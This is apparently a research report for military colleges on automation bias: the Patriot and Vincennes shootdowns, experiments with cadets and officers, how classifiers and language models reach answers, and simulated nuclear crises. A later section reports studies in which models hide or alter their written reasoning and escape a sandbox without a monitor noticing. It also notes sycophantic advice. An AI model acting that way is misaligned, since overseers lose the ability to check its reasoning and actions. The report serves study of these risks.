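A more accurate aid can let fewer mistakes through even if its users catch none of them. Suppose that one aid is right 90% of the time and its users catch half of its mistakes, while another is right 99% of the time and its users catch none. Five wrong answers in 100 get through with the first aid and only one with the second. But nobody catches that one mistake, and in targeting it could mean a strike on a school. The finding is therefore a better argument for making officers practise on advice that contains errors than for choosing worse aids,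 since good systems will give them little practice at catching errors on the job.

Time pressure makes checking even harder and lowers the officer's own accuracy. Lower accuracy is a legitimate reason to rely more on an aid, provided that the aid has not also become less accurate. Often it has, as when snow that hides a vehicle from a tired analyst may also hide it from the classifier.

### A little knowledge of AI

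In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) found that people who know more about AI do not always rely on it more sensibly. They showed pictures of aircraft to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked them whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. Participants did five practice rounds, then ten timed rounds. In most of the timed rounds, they gave an answer, received advice supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct.

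Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, using quiz questions, familiarity with the subject and experience with the tools. People with the least background changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% as background increased, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners' confidence grows faster than their competence. People who know nothing about AI are wary of it, while people who know a little think they understand it but do not yet know where it fails.

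Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the curve measures reliance rather than error. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, little better than guessing. If half of the advice was wrong, as the design suggests, the formula above gives the aid a 47% chance of being right in a disagreement, so switching to its answer was about as likely to be wrong as right. The researchers also could not assign knowledge of AI at random, and people who learn about AI may differ from others in ways that affect how they use advice. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions fully correctly, so there is little data at the top of the scale.

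Even so, it is a useful warning for colleges. The peak was near the average score, so reaching it did not take much knowledge. A two-day introduction that makes cautious officers comfortable with AI could raise their reliance before they have learned its limits. A college would have to test whether it does. The West Point experiment, which used the same aircraft task on cadets with more AI background, is a start.

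Horowitz and Kahn also found that people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds allowed seven seconds instead of ten and hid more of the aircraft, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of having less time from that of seeing less of the aircraft.

### Why people reject good advice

The same paper reviews earlier research on the opposite mistake. People lose trust in a system after they see it fail, even if it is normally very reliable. Very confident people also tend to dismiss good advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's own experiment, participants who had done better in practice changed their answers slightly less often. A more accurate officer should give way less, but this becomes a fault when officers overestimate their accuracy, which is likely if nobody has ever scored their judgements.

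### Patriot, 2003

The best-documented military case of overreliance involves Patriot, an American air-defence system that uses radar to track and shoot down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew.

Early on 23 March 2003, Kuwait time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base when an air-defence battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The screen showed a missile heading straight for the battery. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew had about one minute to decide. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, received no reply, and fired, as their rules allowed.

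The software already counted the lack of an IFF reply among its reasons for classifying something as a missile, so the IFF query was not an independent check. The British board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. That fault contributed to both the wrong label and its apparent confirmation.

The wider air picture was better evidence, and might have shown the crew a friendly aircraft returning home. They could not see that picture because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the software was likely to reclassify the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them much less practice at recognising false alarms.

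False alarms were the main danger in that war. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, amid some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If the software had mislabelled one friendly flight in 1,000, it would have produced 41 false alarms, compared with nine real missiles. The board thought largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. It still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine missiles did any damage. The crews therefore had some basis for trusting the system, but it came from the system's performance against missiles rather than its ability to recognise friendly aircraft.

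Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that operational tests had also shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but that operator training never covered this. Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, warns against putting too much blame on the operators, who largely did what the Army had taught them. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) found that after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles, Patriot officers had also lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of all the aircraft around them. In the formula, this means the officers had a low p and nobody had told them when q was low.

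The other aircraft was an American F/A-18, which the software mistook for a ballistic missile. Breaking Defense reports that this happened after the Army had introduced new safety measures to put humans firmly in control. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the system was in semi-automatic mode in some of the Patriot incidents, and a person confirmed the wrong target. Requiring human approval does little good if the approver has only the machine's label to go on.

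### USS Vincennes, 1988

Writers often present the *Vincennes* as the reverse of Patriot. In a CSET report, Kahn and colleagues claim that the cruiser's combat system, AEGIS, had identified the airliner as civilian, citing a 2018 magazine article. They add that AEGIS showed the aircraft climbing while the crew reported a descent.

The official inquiry supports only part of that account. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the ship's sensor data were accurate and showed a steady climb. But Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that AEGIS "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". People had to make that judgment, so the crew did not overrule a system that had identified the aircraft as civilian.

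The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The decision to fire, which killed all 290 people on board, came seven minutes and five seconds after the first radar detection. Captain Will Rogers had known of the aircraft for about four minutes by then, and had less than a minute at the end to decide.

Early in those seven minutes, the ship's IFF equipment picked up a single signal carrying a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the equipment's search area didn't follow a target unless an operator moved it by hand. A sailor announced an F-14, and the crew entered that label into the combat system. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, noted that the entry turned the report into a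 "positive, authoritative identification". Anyone who then consulted the system would have seen the crew's own mistaken label.

As the aircraft came closer, a petty officer repeatedly reported that it was descending, although his console should have shown it climbing. Rogers's main adviser on air threats passed this on without looking at the readout in front of him. Rogers was watching a large display that could not show altitude in real time. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but the inquiry could not establish that they had reached that view independently, so their agreement may have added little evidence to the petty officer's mistaken report.

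There are competing explanations for the error. Crist's review pointed to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress discard information that conflicts with what they expect to see. *The Vicennes incident*, a paper in the Naval Postgraduate School's archive, explores the possibility that the airliner and another aircraft had swapped computer-assigned track numbers. A sailor who called up the old number might then have read the wrong aircraft's altitude. If so, the problem was partly in how the system presented information to its users.

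The reviewers also disagreed about how much the error mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably did not decide the matter, because an unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and ignored warnings would have looked hostile anyway. Crowe had a stake in the question. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the inquiry contradicted his first public statements that the aircraft was diving and that it was outside its normal air corridor.

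On this evidence, the *Vincennes* is a poor example of algorithm aversion. The crew put too much weight on one machine reading, the stray code, and too little on another, the altitude. General advice to trust the machine more, or less, would not have helped them decide which reading to believe.

### What would have helped the two crews

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita argue more broadly that the Army had organised Patriot to favour the machine, while the Navy had organised AEGIS to favour human judgement. Some of their evidence for the Navy's approach comes from a training manual published in 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it shows little about what the *Vincennes* crew had learned. Still, a college should not teach a single level of suspicion, because the Patriot crew needed to doubt the label on the screen, while the *Vincennes* crew needed to look at the screen and doubt what their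 colleagues were saying.

Both crews could have asked what evidence they had that did not depend on the report. The Patriot crew would have had to request the wider air picture by radio through a neighbouring battery, while the *Vincennes* crew could have read a number on a console a few feet away. Asking would have taken seconds, but each crew was in a hurry to do something else.

Such habits can only fix some of the problem. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that accidents like these begin much earlier, when the people who write military software lose touch with the people who will use it. The British inquiry partly supports this. Patriot's rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which no crew could have rewritten in a minute, were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have been based on the known threat from Iraq.

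After the *Vincennes* incident, Crowe recommended that the Navy look into showing on the large display whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. He also recommended that the senior air-defence officers confirm important reports themselves, particularly reports that change the situation just as the captain is about to fire.

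## Do cadets and officers trust AI too much?

Two shootdowns are too few to show how often officers follow bad advice. Researchers have to give many people the same kind of advice and count how often they follow it. Only a few experiments have done this with military participants, and their results give little support to the fear that cadets obey AI automatically. But most of these experiments used simple tasks, and much of the research on senior officers covers what they say about AI, not how they respond to its advice.

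### The West Point aircraft test

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 West Point cadets the aircraft task that Horowitz and Kahn had used in nine countries in 2022. They invited all 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, and 45% completed the survey for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

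Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. They could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer in the five easier timed rounds, but one of the three features was completely hidden in the five harder ones.

As in the earlier study, participants answered first, then usually received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. One of the nine conditions offered no advice. A short description presented the source as either extensively tested or still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong at random.

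Kahn and colleagues counted mistakes only in the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants could have checked that advice against the picture.

| | West Point cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% (20 trials) | 9.0% (143 trials) |
| Rejected right AI advice | 44.4% (229 trials) | 45.1% (718 trials) |
| Modelled chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

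Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The modelled rates are about twice the raw ones because the model covers only trials in which the AI was wrong, which were about half of the total. The raw figure of 3.9% is a share of all counted trials, including those in which the AI was right. The model also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to AI.

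The cadets' figure is based on only 20 mistakes, so it is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for their modelled rate is 4.4% to 12.1%, but this is entirely below the public's interval of 15.0% to 21.3%.

### Did cadets really reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues treat the 44% as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups were more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice. The number of trials casts doubt on that conclusion. The 236 cadets did 1,180 easier rounds in total, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 of those rounds should have included it. The 516 counted trials are nearly all of them, so the count seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI already agreed. A cadet who correctly identified a friendly aircraft, received matching AI advice and kept the answer would have been recorded as rejecting right advice.

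To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose that the AI was right in half of the 516 trials (258) and that cadets were as accurate as in practice (77%). They would already have had the right answer in about 199 of those 258 trials, leaving about 59 in which the AI could have corrected a mistake. Only about 30 of the 229 supposed rejections would then be real, out of those 59 trials.

The same calculation for the public, who got 52% right in practice, gives about 304 real rejections out of 382. On these assumptions, cadets rejected about half of the useful corrections and the public about four fifths. Accuracy under time pressure was probably different, so these figures are only illustrative. But they show that the two groups could have differed greatly in how well they used good advice, even though their totals were nearly identical at 44% and 45%.

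Counting only disagreements with the AI would give a clearer answer. It would probably also make the cadets look better at resisting wrong advice, because they were right more often to begin with and so had more right answers that wrong advice could change. Even then, a person may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate the two.

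### What a reassuring label is worth

Cadets changed their answers more often when the source was described as well tested (8.5% of the time) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). These figures combine AI and human sources, which cadets treated almost alike (6.5% for AI and 6.1% for humans). Among the young public, the description made almost no difference (11.7% and 11.4%).

Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of "justified confidence", which is close to calibrated reliance. The habit is sensible, since a tested tool usually deserves more weight than an untested one. In this experiment, however, the source labelled well-tested was as likely to be wrong as the other one, so cadets gained nothing by trusting it more.

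The cadets also had no way to check the label, which said that the source had been tested on airplanes "under these conditions". The test conditions are the part of such a claim that an officer most needs to check. The experiment shows that cadets notice a claim about testing, but it does not show whether they would ask to see the results.

### Did training make the difference?

Defense One presented the result as an effect of training. Kahn and colleagues also think this is likely but say they cannot prove it. The experiment did not randomly assign cadets to training, and it had no untrained cadets for comparison.

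The groups differed in other ways too. Among the cadets, 59% were studying science or engineering, compared with 36% of the public group. The public group came from nine countries and included many more women. West Point also selects its students before training them. The model can adjust for sex and age, but not for the factors that lead people to apply to West Point or help them get in.

The three-year gap between the surveys is another problem. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowing about new technology, and that the average person has not learned much about AI since 2022. The first point is convincing, but the second is less so for university students, who have been able to practise with chatbots since the end of that year. Kahn and colleagues themselves attribute part of the cadets' higher AI scores to the spread of such tools.

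Cadets were also much better at the task than the public, which may explain the difference between the groups. People who can identify an aircraft have a good reason to refuse wrong advice about it, whatever they think of AI. The difference remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, which counts against this explanation, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

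The model also gives a reason to doubt that lessons about AI protected the cadets from following wrong advice. Cadets scored almost twice as high as the public on AI knowledge, yet people with more background in AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice once the model controlled for the other factors. The cadets' general military training may have mattered more, since it gives them practice making decisions with serious consequences.

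AI105 cannot have been the cause, because the first class to take it had not yet arrived at West Point in May 2025. The academy could test the course directly by randomly assigning some cadets to take it in the autumn and the rest in the spring, then giving everyone the aircraft task between the two terms.

The experiment also did not cover errors of omission. It counted only mistakes that followed a recommendation, so nobody could overlook an aircraft because the AI had raised no alert. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

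### Australian cadets at a gun camera

In an Australian experiment, AI made no measurable difference to cadets' decisions. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 cadets in 2024 to act as gunners protecting a patrol from 500 metres away. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached or walked past friendly soldiers, and could either click a mouse to shoot or let the clip run. The rules of engagement allowed shooting only after the gunner had positively identified hostile intent.

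The stranger carried a weapon in some clips and a camera or phone in others. Some clips had no labels, while others had boxes and labels like those object-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong. Dobos and colleagues counted a decision as right if it followed the rules of engagement and the laws of war.

Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on how often cadets made the right decision. Cadets seem to have relied on what they saw, even though they often misjudged it. In one set of clips, the stranger held either a rifle or a camera, and the published estimates for the sharper footage imply that cadets decided correctly about 93% of the time when it was a rifle but only about 29% when it was a camera. Correct labels could therefore have prevented many mistakes, but there is no sign that they did.

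With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. In those same clips, correct labels could have raised the chance of a right decision from 50% to 60% without the difference reaching significance. Dobos and colleagues had also told the cadets that the labels might be wrong, and they suggest that some cadets may have ignored the labels for that reason. If so, the warning may have protected cadets from bad labels but also kept them from benefiting from good ones. Testing this would require a second group that received no warning.

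The labels also differed from the advice in the West Point test because they named objects on the screen and did not tell the cadets what to do. Unlike a commander approving a target from a list, the cadets could see the person they were deciding about.

### Israeli personnel and proposed strikes

The largest of these experiments, published as *Black Box Warfare* (2026) in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of a real targeting system. Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, ran it with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system. The gap was widest when the strike was likely to cause heavy collateral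 damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information about the recommendation eliminated the gap, but the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), says only that explanations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations.

Approval rates don't measure how often participants made the wrong decision. Participants who refused more AI-backed strikes may have been rejecting good intelligence or avoiding bad strikes, and it is unclear from the published summaries which they were doing. Greater willingness to approve is an improvement only if the recommendation is sound. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

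The result also seems to conflict with press reports that Israeli operators in Gaza sometimes took as little as 20 seconds to approve a target proposed by Lavender, an AI system that searched for suspected militants. Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, a wary analyst may make little difference once someone more senior has decided how much certainty is enough, and an experiment on individual decisions will not measure this.

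### What senior officers say they trust

All three experiments recorded choices. Asking people how much they trust AI is easier, but their answers can be a poor guide to behaviour, as the West Point results show. Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, yet they averaged 0.61 on a trust scale from 0 to 1 and the public averaged 0.59. Cadets' trust scores also did not predict which of them would follow wrong advice. Cadets were both more excited about AI and more worried about its dangers than the public, and much less likely to believe that it is more accurate than humans.

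This is a reason to be cautious about the main American study of senior officers. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, in which people rate descriptions that vary in several features at once so researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. The officers read about a large war in which the Army used a new AI-enabled technology. Nine features varied, including the technology's precision, its autonomy, the number of civilians it killed and who regulated it. Each officer rated nine scenarios from strong distrust to strong trust, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

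Civilian deaths affected trust the most. Trust was 0.31 lower when the technology killed the largest number of civilians than when it killed two or fewer. Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and machines shared control and 0.59 when systems were fully autonomous. International regulation raised trust by about 0.1 compared with no regulation. Whether China or Russia also had the technology had no measurable effect.

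These officers did not trust AI indiscriminately. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Another wanted accuracy above 95% for any strike system that had no human to hold accountable. That standard is reasonable, but the survey listed how precise each system was and how many people it had killed. Officers would rarely know this when a recommendation appeared on the screen. An officer who demands 95% accuracy might not notice that a tool's accuracy has fallen to 80%.

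The sample was also small. *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko's earlier account of the survey for the Modern War Institute, describes a convenience sample of nearly 100 officers that does not represent the American military. It presents the results as evidence about working with machines on the battlefield, while the later paper applies them to strategic decisions. Lushenko argues that attitudes probably carry over from one level of war to another, but the survey did not test this. Its scenario also did not ask the officers to judge a plan or a target list.

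Officers who say in a survey that they strongly distrust an AI system might still approve its recommendations. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), Lushenko warned that officers can support systems they do not trust. Later, in *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, an Army War College podcast, he blamed military culture, in which leaders describe AI as a game-changing technology that the armed forces must adopt to stay ahead of their enemies.

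### Are younger people more trusting?

In November 2023, Lushenko gave his survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares students at civilian universities to become officers. According to the Modern War Institute article, the cadets trusted AI more than the war-college officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission's success. Lushenko does not think this was misplaced optimism. A cadet who accepts more false identifications for a better chance of success may be making a deliberate trade-off, though a questionable one if the people falsely identified are civilians.

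The two groups differed in age as well as in rank and experience, so the survey cannot show whether experience makes officers more careful, or whether today's cadets will become warier as they are promoted. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, or compare officers of similar age who have had different jobs.

*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), by Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow, questions the common assumption that junior personnel will simply trust AI. On the podcast, Lushenko said the research showed that cadets could be trained to trust "minotaur" warfare, in which an AI system directs human soldiers. (In "centaur" warfare, humans direct the machines.) If he is right, colleges should be careful about which attitude they are training, because a course that makes cadets more comfortable taking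 orders from a machine could also make them worse at spotting a bad order.

In the same discussion, Sparrow warned against deferring to young people just because they grew up with computers, since people can be used to a technology without understanding it. Adam Henschke, another philosopher on the podcast, said that whether people trust a system should be kept separate from whether it deserves their trust. None of Lushenko's surveys could measure whether the systems deserved trust, because the systems were imaginary.

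*Integration of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Military Training* (Martins, 2026) reports a 12-question survey about ordinary chatbots, given in January 2026 to 103 first-year cadets from the Portuguese army and the National Republican Guard, a gendarmerie. ChatGPT was the main tool for 68% of them. Most thought that generative AI helped them follow lessons and come up with ideas, but they found it less useful as tasks became more demanding. Only 27% saw it as an obstacle when they had not yet mastered a topic.

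That 27% is the most relevant figure for colleges, because students who do not know a subject are the least able to notice a chatbot's mistakes. The survey cannot show whether the other cadets were overconfident or had found ways to check the answers. Martins, a major in the Guard, recommends also surveying instructors, so that researchers can compare what cadets think of AI with how they perform.

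## What should officers know about how AI reaches an answer and where it is biased?

To question a model's advice, an officer needs only a rough understanding of how the model gets from input to answer, not the ability to build one. Each step can go wrong in its own way and needs its own check. Current models handle much of this process very well, which makes their remaining mistakes harder to spot.

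### How a classifier labels a vehicle

A drone image reaches a classifier as a grid of numbers that record the colour and brightness of each point. The classifier's first layer multiplies these by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. Early layers usually respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones to combinations such as a row of wheels. The last layer produces a score for each label the classifier can assign, such as "launcher", "fuel truck" or "bus".

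Developers run the classifier on thousands of images that people have labelled, and training software repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the right labels score higher. The final weights are ones that worked on those images. If most of the launchers in the images stood on sand, the sand may raise the launcher score. The classifier could then do well in tests on similar images but badly in a forest.

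Military images are especially likely to be unrepresentative. CSET notes that sensor availability and deliberate deception can both skew the data. An army has many pictures of the roads its drones patrol but few of the places they cannot reach. An enemy who knows that software is used to find launchers can build decoys. An officer should also ask which places and which kinds of decoy are missing from the training images.

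### What a confidence score means

The screen may show a percentage next to the label. Classifiers commonly calculate it by raising e (about 2.72) to the power of each label's score and dividing by the total:

confidence in a label = e^(score of that label) / sum of e^(score) over all labels

Suppose a vehicle scores 4 for launcher, 2 for fuel truck and 1 for bus. The formula gives 84%, 11% and 4%. Now suppose the drone films an irrigation machine, which is not on the list of labels. It scores 3 for launcher, because of its long tube, and 0 for the other two, so the formula gives 91% for launcher. The irrigation machine looks less like a launcher than the first vehicle did, but it gets a higher percentage because it looks even less like a truck or a bus. The percentage compares the labels with one another, so it can be high even when none of them is right.

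A high score is also less reliable when real targets are rare, as with the hostile aircraft in the earlier example. Suppose half of the vehicles in the test images were launchers, and vehicles scored at 90% were launchers 90% of the time, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one vehicle in 100 in the field is a launcher, the odds fall to 9 to 99. Then 11 out of 12 vehicles with that score would not be launchers, even if the images were as clear as those in the test.

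The best check on a confidence score is the system's local record. An officer can ask how many of the last 200 vehicles in the area with scores of about 90% were labeled correctly, according to another source. If about 180 were, labels with that score have been right roughly as often as the score suggests.

The officer should also ask about the threshold, the score below which the software does not draw a box. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but makes errors of omission more likely, because the software leaves more real launchers unmarked.

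### How a language model writes advice

A language model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. It then calculates how likely each token it knows is to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After the words "the bridge can carry", "40 tonnes" and "70 tonnes" might both be likely. The wrong figure would read as smoothly as the right one, so good writing is not evidence of accuracy.

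The model learns the probabilities in training, when developers give it a huge amount of text and adjust its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token. It picks up a great deal of history, doctrine and reasoning this way, but it does not store them as records that it can look up. When the training text contains little about a subject, the model may invent something plausible, such as a citation to a nonexistent paragraph in a real manual.

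CSET gives the shortage of data about war as a reason to expect less from predictions about combat. It also distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. A model may be able to estimate how long a convoy will take to drive 60 kilometres, but nobody has an accurate formula for whether the enemy commander will retreat. Both predictions may appear in the same paragraph of a plan, in the same confident tone.

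After the main training, developers usually fine-tune the model, or train it further on a narrower set of examples. Scale AI made Defense Llama, a planning tool, by fine-tuning a Meta model (Drinkall, 2025, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*). Developers also ask people to rate answers, then train the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. This makes models much more useful, but people often prefer answers that agree with them, so a major who writes "I think we should cross in the north, what do you think?" may get a persuasive case for crossing in the north. The major can easily leave the preference out of the question, then ask for the best case against the model's answer.

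Many systems also search a collection of documents and add relevant passages to the prompt. This lets a model use yesterday's reports, which weren't in its training data, and lets an officer check the sources. However, the search may miss the most important report or find an outdated one, as might have happened with the old map of the school in Minab. The model can also misstate a passage that it cites correctly. A report of a "possible withdrawal" may become a withdrawal in the summary, so the officer has to read the source itself.

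### Asking the same question again

A language model usually picks each next token at random, with likelier tokens having a better chance, and one different word early on can lead to a different recommendation. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, asked Microsoft's Copilot which military documents it could usefully summarise. When they repeated the conversation on another day, they got extra suggestions for no apparent reason. Copilot then ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which is now old, but it still summarised a handbook and a mission report well.

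Newer models still give different answers to the same question, especially when it calls for judgement. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and asked eight models to choose from a fixed list of options. Seventy-six scenarios were about how far to escalate a crisis. The rest covered arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. They turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences, and gave each prompt to each model five times.

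The models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. Some of this inconsistency is expected, because the escalation questions had five options and the scenarios were deliberately ambiguous. On whether to build nuclear weapons, where nearly every answer was no, the five runs agreed 99% of the time. Human advisers might also disagree about the harder cases, but Jensen and colleagues did not ask any.

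A staff that asks only once cannot see this variation. Suppose a model recommends the northern crossing 80% of the time and the southern one 20% of the time. One brigade in five would receive a confident argument for the south, with no sign that the model usually recommends the north. Asking five times would probably reveal the variation, since all five answers would agree only about a third of the time. But even full agreement would be limited evidence that the recommendation is sound, because all five runs rely on the same training and the same documents. In the benchmark, Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also used nuclear weapons most often.

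The wording and layout of a question can also affect a model's answer. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options in every run. In the arms-control scenarios, Llama picked the second option listed 65% of the time, but in the escalation scenarios the order made little difference to any model. A staff that asks a model to compare courses of action should therefore repeat the question at least once with the options in a different order.

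The researchers also tested adding two ideas to the escalation prompts: that the crisis threatened the state's survival, and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. Nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points each for GPT and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. A threat to survival is relevant information, so some change may be reasonable. But a staff officer who types "we are about to be overrun" should know that the phrase may affect the advice, and that the size of the effect depends on the model.

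### Why a model's reasoning is not a reliable record

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps often help the model get the right answer, and they give an officer something to check. But the model generates the steps as text, just as it generates the answer, and they do not show the calculations that produce either. If an officer asks afterwards why the model recommended a course of action, the model generates new text, which may give reasons that played no part in the recommendation.

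The gap may be growing. In December 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the paper behind the report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

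One of the tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The best model tested before it managed only six-minute problems. This means a model can do a lot of reasoning that nobody can read, so a short explanation may leave out most of the work behind an answer, whether the answer is right or wrong.

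Recent models are also better at leaving things out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, but they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that in medium-length reasoning, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to change its written reasoning in about 61% of cases, compared with about 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 2% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. An earlier OpenAI study of 13 models had found rates between 0.1% and 15.4%, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*.

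These tests measure what models can do when instructed, not how often they leave something important out of an ordinary staff estimate. 凤凰网 notes that the institute gave no figure for normal use. OpenAI also found that Astra did better than its predecessor on several broader safety tests.

Monitoring a model's actions has limits too. The institute told models to try to escape a sandbox, a closed test environment, while a monitoring program checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The developer's safeguards were off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. This matters most when officers supervise AI agents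 that can send messages or change files, because a clean activity log does not prove that nothing went wrong.

The institute still considers monitoring useful, and officers should still read a model's reasoning, because it may contain false statements that they can check. They can also test whether a stated reason affected the recommendation. If a model recommends the northern bridge "because it can carry tanks", the officer can change the prompt to say that the bridge cannot carry tanks, then run it several times. If the model still recommends that bridge in most runs, the stated reason probably did not determine its recommendation.

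### How models behave in simulated crises

Jensen and colleagues' benchmark is one of three recent studies of what models choose in a crisis. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had models play the opposing leaders of two nuclear powers. Drinkall had models run six countries in an air war and counted how often they chose to attack civilian targets.

| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues | Drinkall |
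|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | Eight, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Llama 3.1 |
| Scenarios | 7 | 151 | 1, set in three regions |
| Runs | 21 games with 329 turns in total | 5 per prompt, about 380,000 answers in total | 90 simulations of 14 turns each |
| Human players for comparison | None | None | None |

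The results of the two nuclear studies seem to conflict. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games. In the benchmark, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its escalation answers. Threats were more common, and the share of answers that chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

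Part of the difference comes from counting whole games rather than single decisions. A game in Payne's study lasted about 16 turns, and the two sides together made about 31 decisions. If each decision carried a separate 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it at least once. That is still far below 95%, and the rules of the game probably account for some of the rest. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. Players could see the results of earlier turns, so they had evidence that escalation helped them win.

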